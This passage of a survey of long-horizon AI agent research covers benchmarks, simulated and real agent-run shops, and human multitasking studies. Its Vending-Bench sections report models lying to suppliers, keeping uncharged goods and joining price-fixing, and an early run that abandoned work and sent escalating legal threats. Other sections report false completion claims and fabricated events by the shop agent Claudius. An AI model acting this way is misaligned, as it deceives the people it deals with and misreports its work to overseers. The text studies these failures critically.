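Even an agent that remembers every instruction can produce parts that do not fit together. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what a finished task requires as a graph with three kinds of connection among evidence, decisions and required effects, such as an updated record or a finished report.

- **Grounding** connects a decision to the evidence and rules that support it. In the Vienna trip, the client's latest e-mail determines the meeting date.
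- **Coupling** is a condition that several decisions or effects must meet together. The flight and hotel must cost less than €900 in total.
- **Realization** connects a decision to everything that must reflect it. The new meeting date affects the flights, the hotel, the calendar and the note to the client.

In set notation, the connections are

grounding ⊆ E × D

realization ⊆ D × Y

coupling = a collection of pairs (S, ψ), where S ⊆ D ∪ Y

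A grounding connection pairs one piece of evidence with one decision, and a realization connection pairs one decision with one effect. A coupling can involve any number of parts, so it needs a different form, in which S is the set of parts and ψ is the condition they share. For example, a checklist with one line for each booking can confirm that the hotel and flight exist, but it needs a separate line for their combined price.

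The graph also records when a requirement applies and to whom. For example, a rule might require an explanation for every late invoice. An agent that explains the first one well but overlooks two others has not met the requirement.

Hao and colleagues give two cases in which the model Qwen3.6-27B failed and then did better on a second attempt. In the first, it had to plan four weeks of production after a disruption. It allocated 970 units of a component when only 770 were available, because it treated an earlier delivery as additional stock. It also planned to produce 3,920 kits when only 3,250 trays were available. On the second attempt, it used 760 units of the component and limited production to 3,250 kits.

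In the second case, the model prepared a training schedule and a matching publication record. The two documents agreed, but both left out two of the six employees due for training. The schedule also included an instructor on 16 February whose certificate expired on 12 February. Agreement between two documents is weak evidence that either is right, since one may repeat the other's mistake. On the second attempt, the model included all six employees and scheduled the instructor for 11 February. The model could do the work correctly in both cases but did not do so reliably, though two chosen examples cannot show how often this happens.

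Tests on programming projects can measure one form of inconsistency, breaking code that already worked. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 99.1% of the checks on functions that had worked before it started, but it broke at least one of those functions in about 22% of its runs. A weaker agent may do less damage simply because it changes less. DeepSeek-V3.1 preserved all existing functions in 88.3% of its runs, the best result of any agent, but it met only a quarter of the new requirements.

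### Weak self-checking

The agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 at launch spent little effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Verification made up about 10% of their activity, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model. The agents failed most of the tasks, so the small share of repair does not mean they had little to fix. In the expense-claim task, one agent read the account rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the form could still have wrong fields or missing documents.

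Some mistakes also cause harm that the task's stated goal doesn't cover. One OSWorld 2.0 agent uploaded a project as requested but included a secret access key in the files. Another had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Both actions advanced the task, so checking only for the requested result could miss the harm.

Feng and colleagues measured how much reliable feedback helps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed an average of 16.7% of projects in a single attempt, and 25% at least once in three independent attempts. When it received the test results after each attempt and could continue its work, it passed 55% after three rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts. Feng and colleagues call the benefit of self-correction marginal, but it is large in these results.

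This feedback came from the same tests that determined the score. An employee rarely has tests that reveal every remaining fault in a project. The result shows that the model could repair many of its mistakes once it knew about them, but not that it could have found them by itself.

A plan written by a person, with no code in it, helped about as much as the three rounds of feedback. With the plan, Opus 4.6 passed 58.3% of projects and took 15.4 minutes on average, compared with 43.8 minutes with feedback. The small difference in pass rate could be chance, since there were only 20 projects. The difference in time is clearer, because the plan helped the agent avoid a wrong approach instead of repairing it afterwards. The plans may also include knowledge the person gained by studying the solution, which would make the comparison too favourable to human help.

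### Stopping too early

An agent that checks its work poorly may stop before the task is done. Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs in the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. In 124 of them (19%), the agent stopped by itself before the time limit. Fourteen of these runs had scores of at least 0.75. On the legal task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87.

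Kimi K2.6 had completed only 11% of the work on average when it stopped early. In such runs, the agent may have been unable to continue, rather than having mistaken the task for finished. These failures need a different fix from those caused by a missed final check.

In the second version, the harness tested each completion claim and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished 24 times on average and MiniMax M3 58 times. Across all models, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed.

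These counts exaggerate how often an agent would give a user false assurance. An agent could try again after each rejected claim, so one failed run could produce dozens of claims. Agents may also have used claims as a convenient way to test their work. But the first claims came so early, on tasks that often took an hour or more, that overconfidence is probably part of the explanation.

In many Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent can see a few simple tests, but most of the score depends on hidden tests with renamed fields, missing values or damaged images. This makes it harder for the agent to know when to stop. A careful agent would test such cases itself, but agents may sometimes wrongly declare a task finished because they are unsure how much protection against unusual inputs the user wanted.

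In tests by Feng and colleagues, 38.3% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.0% of runs by DeepSeek-V3.1 were below 30% completion, so their statement that most tasks stall before that point does not hold for every model. They read 50 failed runs and found that agents commonly got stuck in a loop, making a superficial change, running the same command and getting the same error. The agents kept working without reconsidering their plans, so more time alone would probably not have helped.

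### Running out of time

Time limits ended far more runs than early stopping did. In the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of the 660 failed runs were still in progress at the 90-minute limit. Each model's timed-out runs had average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, so most were not close to success and a few extra minutes would seldom have been enough.

In the second version, which has a three-hour limit, about 42% of the successful runs reached a passing score after the first hour, and 21% did so after the second. The benefit of the extra time depended heavily on the model. Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks within an hour, based on half-hourly checks, while half of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved took it more than 141 minutes.

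When a benchmark has a time limit, scores also depend on how fast a company's computers run its model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 58 steps on the tasks it solved, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But each of hy4's steps took 141 seconds on average, so it could complete fewer than 80 steps in three hours. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. Faster hardware could raise its score without improving its ability to plan or check its work.

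Extra time becomes expensive because each step usually resends the growing history. The third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending but only 21% of the successes. Astra cost about $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it did not. For every model, at least 83% of the spending went to tasks it never solved. These estimates use list prices without discounts for repeated text, so actual bills could be much lower.

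More steps do not help every agent either. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. An agent that has settled on a wrong result benefits from more steps only if it uses them to recheck that result.

### Training on long tasks

Training can reduce some of these failures. Hao and colleagues used their graphs to generate office tasks with conflicting records, shared limits and several documents to update. Two Qwen3.6 models attempted each task five times. A separate AI judge inspected the files, ran checks and kept only the runs that met every requirement. Each model then trained on 8,957 of its own successful runs.

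The researchers tested the models on three benchmarks not used in training. AutomationBench covers work across business software, JobBench covers professional tasks, and Harvey LAB covers legal work.

| Model | Training | AutomationBench, tasks passed | JobBench Main, weighted score | Harvey LAB, criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Before | 14.3% | 14.1 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | After | 18.3% | 18.5 | 77.9% |
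| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Before | 9.0% | 11.8 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | After | 13.5% | 15.0 | 58.3% |

Both models improved modestly but consistently on all three benchmarks. They learned from their own successes, so they did not need a stronger model to demonstrate the work. The training may mainly have made them more consistent at things they could already do sometimes, which fits the two cases where a second attempt went better.

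The choice of judge mattered as much as the choice of tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model passed 13.2% of AutomationBench tasks, slightly fewer than before training, when the judge that selected its training runs could only read a text description of the files. It passed 18.3% when the judge could open the files and run its own checks. Training on incorrect runs that look complete can therefore cancel the benefit of training. Scores also rose on every benchmark as the tasks covered more professional fields, from 16 to 128, with the number of training runs held constant. These comparisons do not show how much the graph itself contributed.

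*T1* (2026) trained a model on long terminal tasks. Its average score on the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench rose from 18.9 to 23.6 after training on example runs, and to 27.9 after reinforcement learning. These scores give partial credit, so they do not show how many more tasks the model finished. Several of the same researchers built that benchmark, but the model also improved on Terminal-Bench Hard, from 20.0% to 38.0% of tasks.

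Very long runs pose another problem for training, because they may not fit in a model's context window. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cut such runs into overlapping pieces and then used reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce AI research papers, the resulting 106-billion-parameter model scored about 11 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, a model roughly ten times as large. Because this compares two different models, it measures the gain from training on long runs less directly than testing one model before and after would.

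## Simulated and real businesses run by agents

Unlike a benchmark task, a business has no finished state that a tester can check, and an agent's choices in the first week limit what it can do in the tenth. If it spends most of its cash on drinks that nobody buys, it can't afford better stock later. Researchers have studied agents in a few real shops and in simulations, which, unlike the shops, they can repeat.

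### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built the best-known simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a language model runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so it runs out of money after 250 days if it sells nothing. It has to find products that sell, order them, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash, each of which is easy by itself.

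The agent can send e-mail, search the web, check its bank balance and see what is in storage. It instructs a second agent to do the physical work of filling the machine, emptying the cash box and changing prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also wait for the next day.

To buy stock, the agent e-mails wholesalers. GPT-4o writes their replies using information about the real companies, and the goods arrive a few days after an order. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

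| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person | $844 | (one run only) | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline comes from one person who played once, for five hours, without knowing the game beforehand. That run covered 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 120, so the model had more time to earn. The model also earned more per day, about $14 compared with $5. But one run isn't enough to tell how often people fail. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried, which is plausible but untested.

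Sonnet was also unreliable, which its average doesn't show. Its net worth rose in three of its five runs, while o3-mini's rose in four of five but by much less.

### How the first runs collapsed

Most collapses began when an agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. The supplier's e-mail gave an expected arrival date, and the agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of that date. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agents treated this error as a crisis and made the situation worse, whereas a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

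In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules and believed that ten days without sales would end the game. It declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the fee to the FBI as a financial crime, then refused to do any more work. It still had $476 of its original $500. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

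The original mistakes were small and easy to fix. The later messages caused the damage, much as in the running-sum experiment, where a history full of errors made new errors more likely. Backlund and Petersson did not rerun a failed game with the alarmed messages removed, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then noticed that a delivery e-mail had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

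### Whether memory caused the collapses

The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, but the harness gave them only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, so their context windows never filled up. The history usually reached the 30,000-token limit, and seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days later. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped before reaching the limit.

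Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped, and concluded that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns. Growing input can't have stopped Sonnet's sales, because the input stops growing once the memory is full, and sales stopped 51 days after that. But once the memory is full, each new message also pushes out an old one, and the agent may lose something it needs. A correlation across nine averages is too weak to rule this out.

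Two other facts make forgetting less likely to be the main cause. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, though there were only five runs of each. The agent made the delivery mistake by misunderstanding a recent e-mail rather than forgetting it. The agents also had a notepad and a searchable database with no stated size limit. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read one back.

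### A full year from $500

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the game to a simulated year and makes it harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders, however. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock adds nothing.

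Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 early in 2026. The best models now earn nearly twice as much, according to the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026).

| Model | Multiple of the $500 start | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | $10,937 |
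| Grok 4.7 | 21 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.07 | $35 |

These are averages of five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, so the order of the models in the middle is uncertain. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is too large to be explained by this uncertainty. It is also surprising, since Opus 5.5 has the highest reported score on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. A model that is good at finishing bounded tasks is evidently not always good at running a business for a year.

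The leading models no longer collapse the way the first ones did. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate through the whole year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Differences between the top models are therefore more likely to come from commercial judgement than from the ability to keep going.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, assuming a profit of $206 a day for 302 days. GPT-6 Astra's average is about a quarter of that. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the research institute Epoch AI, calls that strategy a strong human one and says that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. That goes too far, because Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 without having people play the game. It has published only one person's result, which was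 from the first version of the test and scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

A straight line through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month. At that pace, the record would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But the line leaves out new models that didn't set a record, so it is a poor guide to how the next release will do. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, earned less than Claude Opus 4.6 had in the winter.

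### What a bank balance rewards

The instructions tell the agent that only its final balance matters, and several models deceived suppliers to increase it. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices its previous distributor had charged, reduced them by about a fifth and told a new supplier that this was what it had paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Because models also misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

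In a separate version with several machines at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. A higher balance can therefore reflect either better planning or fewer scruples. But a high score doesn't require deception, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

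It is also hard to tell from a final balance what an agent did wrong. If an agent ends the year with $5,000, it may have ordered badly in March or priced badly all year. For this reason, *AutoVend* (2026) measures an agent's performance at each of several vending sites and over time. It also lists newer simulations of supermarkets, online shops and warehouses that several shops share. Some tests compare agents with a simple program as well as with one another. In 2026 trials of a simulated company that starts with $1 million, only three leading models finished with more than that, and a fixed set of rules beat all of them. This comparison is more informative than an estimate of what a skilled person might earn, because it uses a measured result.

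### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging program. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. They also acted as its wholesaler, but the agent was not told this.

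Claudius was good at finding unusual products, but the shop lost money. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it began selling metal cubes after an employee asked for a tungsten one. But it quoted prices for the cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them. It announced that it would stop, but was offering them again within days.

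The agent also invented things. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, a cartoon family. The next morning it said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal later that day, after recording an imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team in its notes. Anthropic says it doesn't know what set off this episode or how the agent recovered.

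Some of these failures have little to do with the length of the task. Pricing a tungsten cube badly, for example, is a single bad decision. The discounts that came back do relate to length, because the agent had agreed to a rule and then broke it within a week.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business did much better in the second phase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the agent opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic had changed many things at once, including the model, which was now Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost, and the agent could track its customers, browse suppliers' websites, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. New instructions also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers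 one of the most effective changes.

Two more agents joined the business. One designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, often at a profit. The other, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, which made it a poor check on Claudius's mistakes.

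The model, the tools, the instructions and the staff all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. People at Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier for the agent to sell metal cubes at a profit.

The agents were still easy to fool, and people had to intervene in all three of these cases. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both managers were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, although the vote was only about the existing one's name.

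A harder test followed in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tried to get free goods. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Whether the customers are friendly office workers or determined reporters may matter more for such a shop than which model runs it.

### Agents with a shared goal on the open web

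The group AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several agents, each with its own computer, share a chat and work toward a common goal on real websites. It began in April 2025 with four agents that had to choose a charity and raise money for it. They collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. At first the public could watch and message the agents, so some of that money came from attention an ordinary fundraiser would not get.

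Later that year the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer helped run the evening. While preparing, the agents spent time on a 93-person contact list that did not exist, which any of them could have discovered by trying to open the file. A false report can waste a single agent's time, but in a group it can become a coordination problem, because the other agents plan around it too and each repetition in the chat makes it look better established.

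### A shop with employees

Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in April 2026 as a larger trial. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the task of making a profit, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the store's name and stock, hired painters and a carpenter, interviewed applicants by phone and took on two employees.

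Some of the early mistakes came from failing to keep track of things. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the agent failed to schedule any staff, so the shop stayed closed for three days. The agent also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then put them on sale.

A longer lapse came to light in August. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal only after that prompt, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The policy was still in Luna's records, but nothing had prompted Luna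 to look for it when the employee kept arriving late, which is a failure of prospective memory.

After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Revenue was about $20,000, and the bill for the AI model alone was about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report based on other press coverage. These figures imply that the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, leaving only $2,500 for wages, stock, furniture and everything else. That can't be enough, so Andon Labs is probably paying some costs outside Luna's budget, and the true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Stan notes that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

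The shop's revenue hasn't covered its rent, but this loss doesn't prove that the agent manages worse than a person would. Andon Labs agreed to the rent, many new shops lose money in their first months, and no human manager ran a similar shop nearby for comparison. But some of the agent's decisions look poor by any standard, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

The shop is also good publicity for the company that runs it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing. The founders say they want to find out what agents can't yet do, and much of what they have disclosed is unflattering. But nearly all the details come from them, so readers can't check how many other incidents there were.

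### Repeatable runs and real customers

The simulation's main advantage is that every model starts from the same position and can play several times, so if one model earns $15,000 on average and another $5,000, the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the designers decide how suppliers and customers behave, so the simulation can include only surprises that somebody has already thought of. For example, no simulated customer in the first version proposed an illegal onion contract, as a real customer did. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the second version because of what it had seen at its real machines.

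A real shop produces surprises that nobody has to design, but each shop is only one trial. The same agent might have looked competent in a less hostile newsroom or on a busier San Francisco street. People also step in when something goes wrong, for example by restocking shelves, correcting the agent's reading of employment law or reminding it of its own policies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company's staff may help agents with orders and physical work for a fee, so the accounts can include some of this labour. They don't include the value of rescuing an agent from a bad contract, which may be far greater. A weekly count of such rescues, with the time each took, would measure the agents' independence better than profit does.

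Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, describes combining the two approaches by turning the operating histories of real cafés, shops and radio stations into tests that anyone can repeat. A tester could then give ten models the history of the week in which Luna's employee was late for the fifth time, and see which models look up the attendance policy. Such a test can't show how the employee or the customers would have responded to a manager that acted differently.

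## Several tasks at once: agents and human multitasking

A shop manager has to deal with deliveries, customers and staff on the same day. Luna did this badly when it lost track of its own attendance policy, but people also lose time and forget things when they handle several tasks at once. Psychologists have measured these effects since the 1920s, and their results are a fairer standard for agents than perfect performance.

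### What it costs people to switch

*Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching* (Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans, 2001) describes a 1927 experiment in which Jersild gave people columns of two-digit numbers. Participants either did the same calculation on every number, such as adding 6, or alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3. Alternating took longer, and the extra time grew when the calculations were harder, such as adding 17 and subtracting 13.

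Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people pairs of characters such as G7 and had them classify either the digit as even or odd or the letter as a consonant or vowel. The task changed every two trials in five experiments and every four in another, so people always knew when a switch was coming. They still responded more slowly just after a switch. Having up to 0.6 seconds to prepare reduced the delay, but a large part remained even with 1.2 seconds. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can finish switching tasks only once they see the next item to work on.

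Later experiments of this kind show roughly how long the delay is. In *The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control*, 110 people switched between a task about food and a task about digits. Their average response time rose from 543 to 610 milliseconds when they switched to the food task and from 606 to 773 when they switched to the digit task. In *On the relevance of the alpha frequency oscillation's small-world network architecture*, switching delayed people by 99 milliseconds when they had to remember the order of the tasks, but only 47 when a cue told them what to do. Accuracy also fell, from 94.1% on repeated tasks to 91.6% on switches.

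Rubinstein and colleagues tried to find out what happens during the delay. In four experiments, people sorted geometric shapes or did arithmetic, either repeating one task or alternating between two. Complex rules made switching slower, and cues made it faster. The cues saved about the same amount of time whether the rules were simple or complex. If T is the cost of a switch, this suggests

T = g + r

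where g is the time needed to change the goal, which a cue shortens, and r is the time needed to call up the new rules, which complexity lengthens. If both factors affected the same stage, a cue would probably save more time in one condition than in the other.

Psychologists still disagree about this interpretation. *Executive Control of Thought and Action*, a critical review, notes that the results can be explained without a separate control process. Hazeltine's *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?* (2024) adds that researchers don't agree on what counts as a task switch. They do agree that the delay exists. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) finds that people are substantially slower and usually make more errors just after a switch, and that preparation reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

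### Ten jobs a day in an office

González and Mark followed 14 analysts, software developers and managers at an investment company to see how often they switched activities (*Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, 2004). A researcher sat behind each person for three days and timed every phone call, document and conversation to the second. Excluding formal meetings and breaks, people spent an average of 3 minutes 8 seconds on an activity before switching to another.

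Many of these changes were between parts of the same job, such as a spreadsheet and a phone call about it. González and Mark therefore grouped related activities into "working spheres", such as a project or a problem that a client had reported. People worked in about ten spheres a day. They spent about 11.5 minutes in one before moving to another, and about 34 minutes in each over the day. This means they returned to a typical sphere about twice after leaving it.

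The delays measured in the laboratory are far too short to matter here. At one change every three minutes, these workers made about 120 changes a day, so a delay of 170 milliseconds per change would total about 20 seconds. The larger losses must come from finding one's place again and from tasks that are never resumed. González and Mark cite an earlier study in which people did not return to their original task after 41% of interruptions, though some of those tasks may no longer have needed doing.

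The workers said that frequent changes were normal and not always harmful, and the study did not measure how many mistakes these changes caused. It covered one company in a hectic business, before smartphones and modern chat programs. In a second study, *Managing Currents of Work* (2005), the same researchers observed 36 workers at two companies and found that people cope by constantly updating their overview of their work.

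### Simple errands that defeat people with normal test scores

Some people can do each task well and still fail to manage several at once. In 1991, Shallice and Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, the patients performed well on a wide range of conventional tests of planning and control, but had noticeable difficulty with two new tasks that required them to organize their own behaviour and set priorities among competing demands.

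The Multiple Errands Test came out of this work. A person goes to a hospital or shopping area with a list of easy errands, such as buying certain items, writing down a piece of information and going to a particular place. The person must also follow arbitrary rules. An examiner walks along and counts errands left out and rules broken, as *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* describes.

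Conventional tests miss the problem because the examiner organizes the tasks. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains that these tests rarely require people to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The errands test better predicts difficulties in everyday life, but it is slow and expensive, and it is hard to repeat consistently because no two shopping areas are alike.

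Three patients are enough to show that a person can have one of these abilities without the other, but not how common this is. It is worth checking whether the same is true of agents, since most benchmarks also give them one well-defined task at a time. A high score on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee that an agent can manage five of those tasks in one afternoon.

### A simulated week of things to remember

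*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents remember to do things later while they are busy with something else. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test this ability, called prospective memory, in people. The agent plays through seven days divided into 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene and must choose one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee or toasting bread. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with distractions.

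At one breakfast, for example, the options on the menu are to take an antibiotic, finish an intake form, grab a grocery bag, pick up a hold and clean a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The form is also part of a real task, but the agent should complete it only after it appears on an appointment website.

The week has 81 scored tasks. Some are due at a set time and others when something happens, and seven carry over to a later day. Eleven messages cancel or change earlier instructions. The scenes don't show the time, so the agent has to ask for it. The agent also has to check its e-mail, calendar, bank balance and other sources unprompted, because 15 tasks depend on news that appears only there. The designers confirmed that an agent could complete every task on time if it checked everything necessary.

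The score, called F1, penalizes both forgotten tasks and unnecessary actions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number of wrong or badly timed actions, and FN the number of due actions it missed. An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and added 20 wrong actions would score 120/161, or about 75%.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models with several harnesses. One let the agent keep a to-do list of up to five items. Another let it turn on a reminder, sent every 30 or 60 simulated minutes, to consider checking for news. A third added three helper agents that suggested what to check and what to do.

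| Model | Basic agent | To-do list | Optional reminders | Three helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.9% | 74.8% | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| Mistral Large | 75.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 50.9% |
| Mistral Small | 52.6% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.4% | 51.7% | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
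| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 71.9% | 25.7% |
| Average | 60.0% | 62.8% | 65.1% | 45.2% |

The best GPT-5.4 agent scored 79.1%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives its score as 65.1%, which is the average of all eight models with optional reminders. Each figure comes from one run through one simulated week, so small differences mean little. Even the 30-point gain with reminders of Qwen3-8B, the smallest Qwen model, may be partly luck, since reminders lowered the score of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

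### Agents that do not look

The agents did worst on tasks that depended on news they had to look for. In one run, a GPT-5.4 agent should have acted when a library reserved a book, but it never opened the library's page. Across all eight models, the basic agents completed 46.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but none of those that depended on e-mail, the bank balance, a waiting list or a delivery.

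The eight basic agents checked for news only 106 times in 640 steps, or about once every six steps. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes doubled the checking and raised success on the tasks with hidden news (leaving out the clock) to 15.8%, or 19 out of 120, but wrong actions also rose from 199 to 489. The three helpers made 1,661 checks but completed only 5% of these tasks, so finding the news was not enough, and the agents also had to connect it to the right task.

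Liu and Gabriel call such monitoring a bottleneck, but the main pattern they report is that methods that catch more due tasks often take more unnecessary actions. Monitoring is the weakest ability in their test, yet it accounts for only part of the lost points. An agent that missed all 15 monitoring tasks and did everything else perfectly would still score about 90%. Agents also forgot things they had already read. No set-up completed more than half of the tasks carried over to a later day, or more than half of those whose instructions had changed.

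A better harness could solve part of the problem. A program can check a mailbox every minute using almost no compute and pass new messages to the agent, much as a phone alerts its owner. The test excludes such alerts by design, so it measures how well agents remember to check on their own.

### A second request pushes out the first

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation closer to an interruption. Early in a conversation, a user mentions, for example, that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, and the conversation then moves on to other topics. When the user later writes "I've arrived", the model should remind them about the cello without being asked.

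The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks in several versions. In one version, the later message also contains an unrelated request. In another, the danger has already passed, for instance because the user has restored a security setting, so the model should not mention it.

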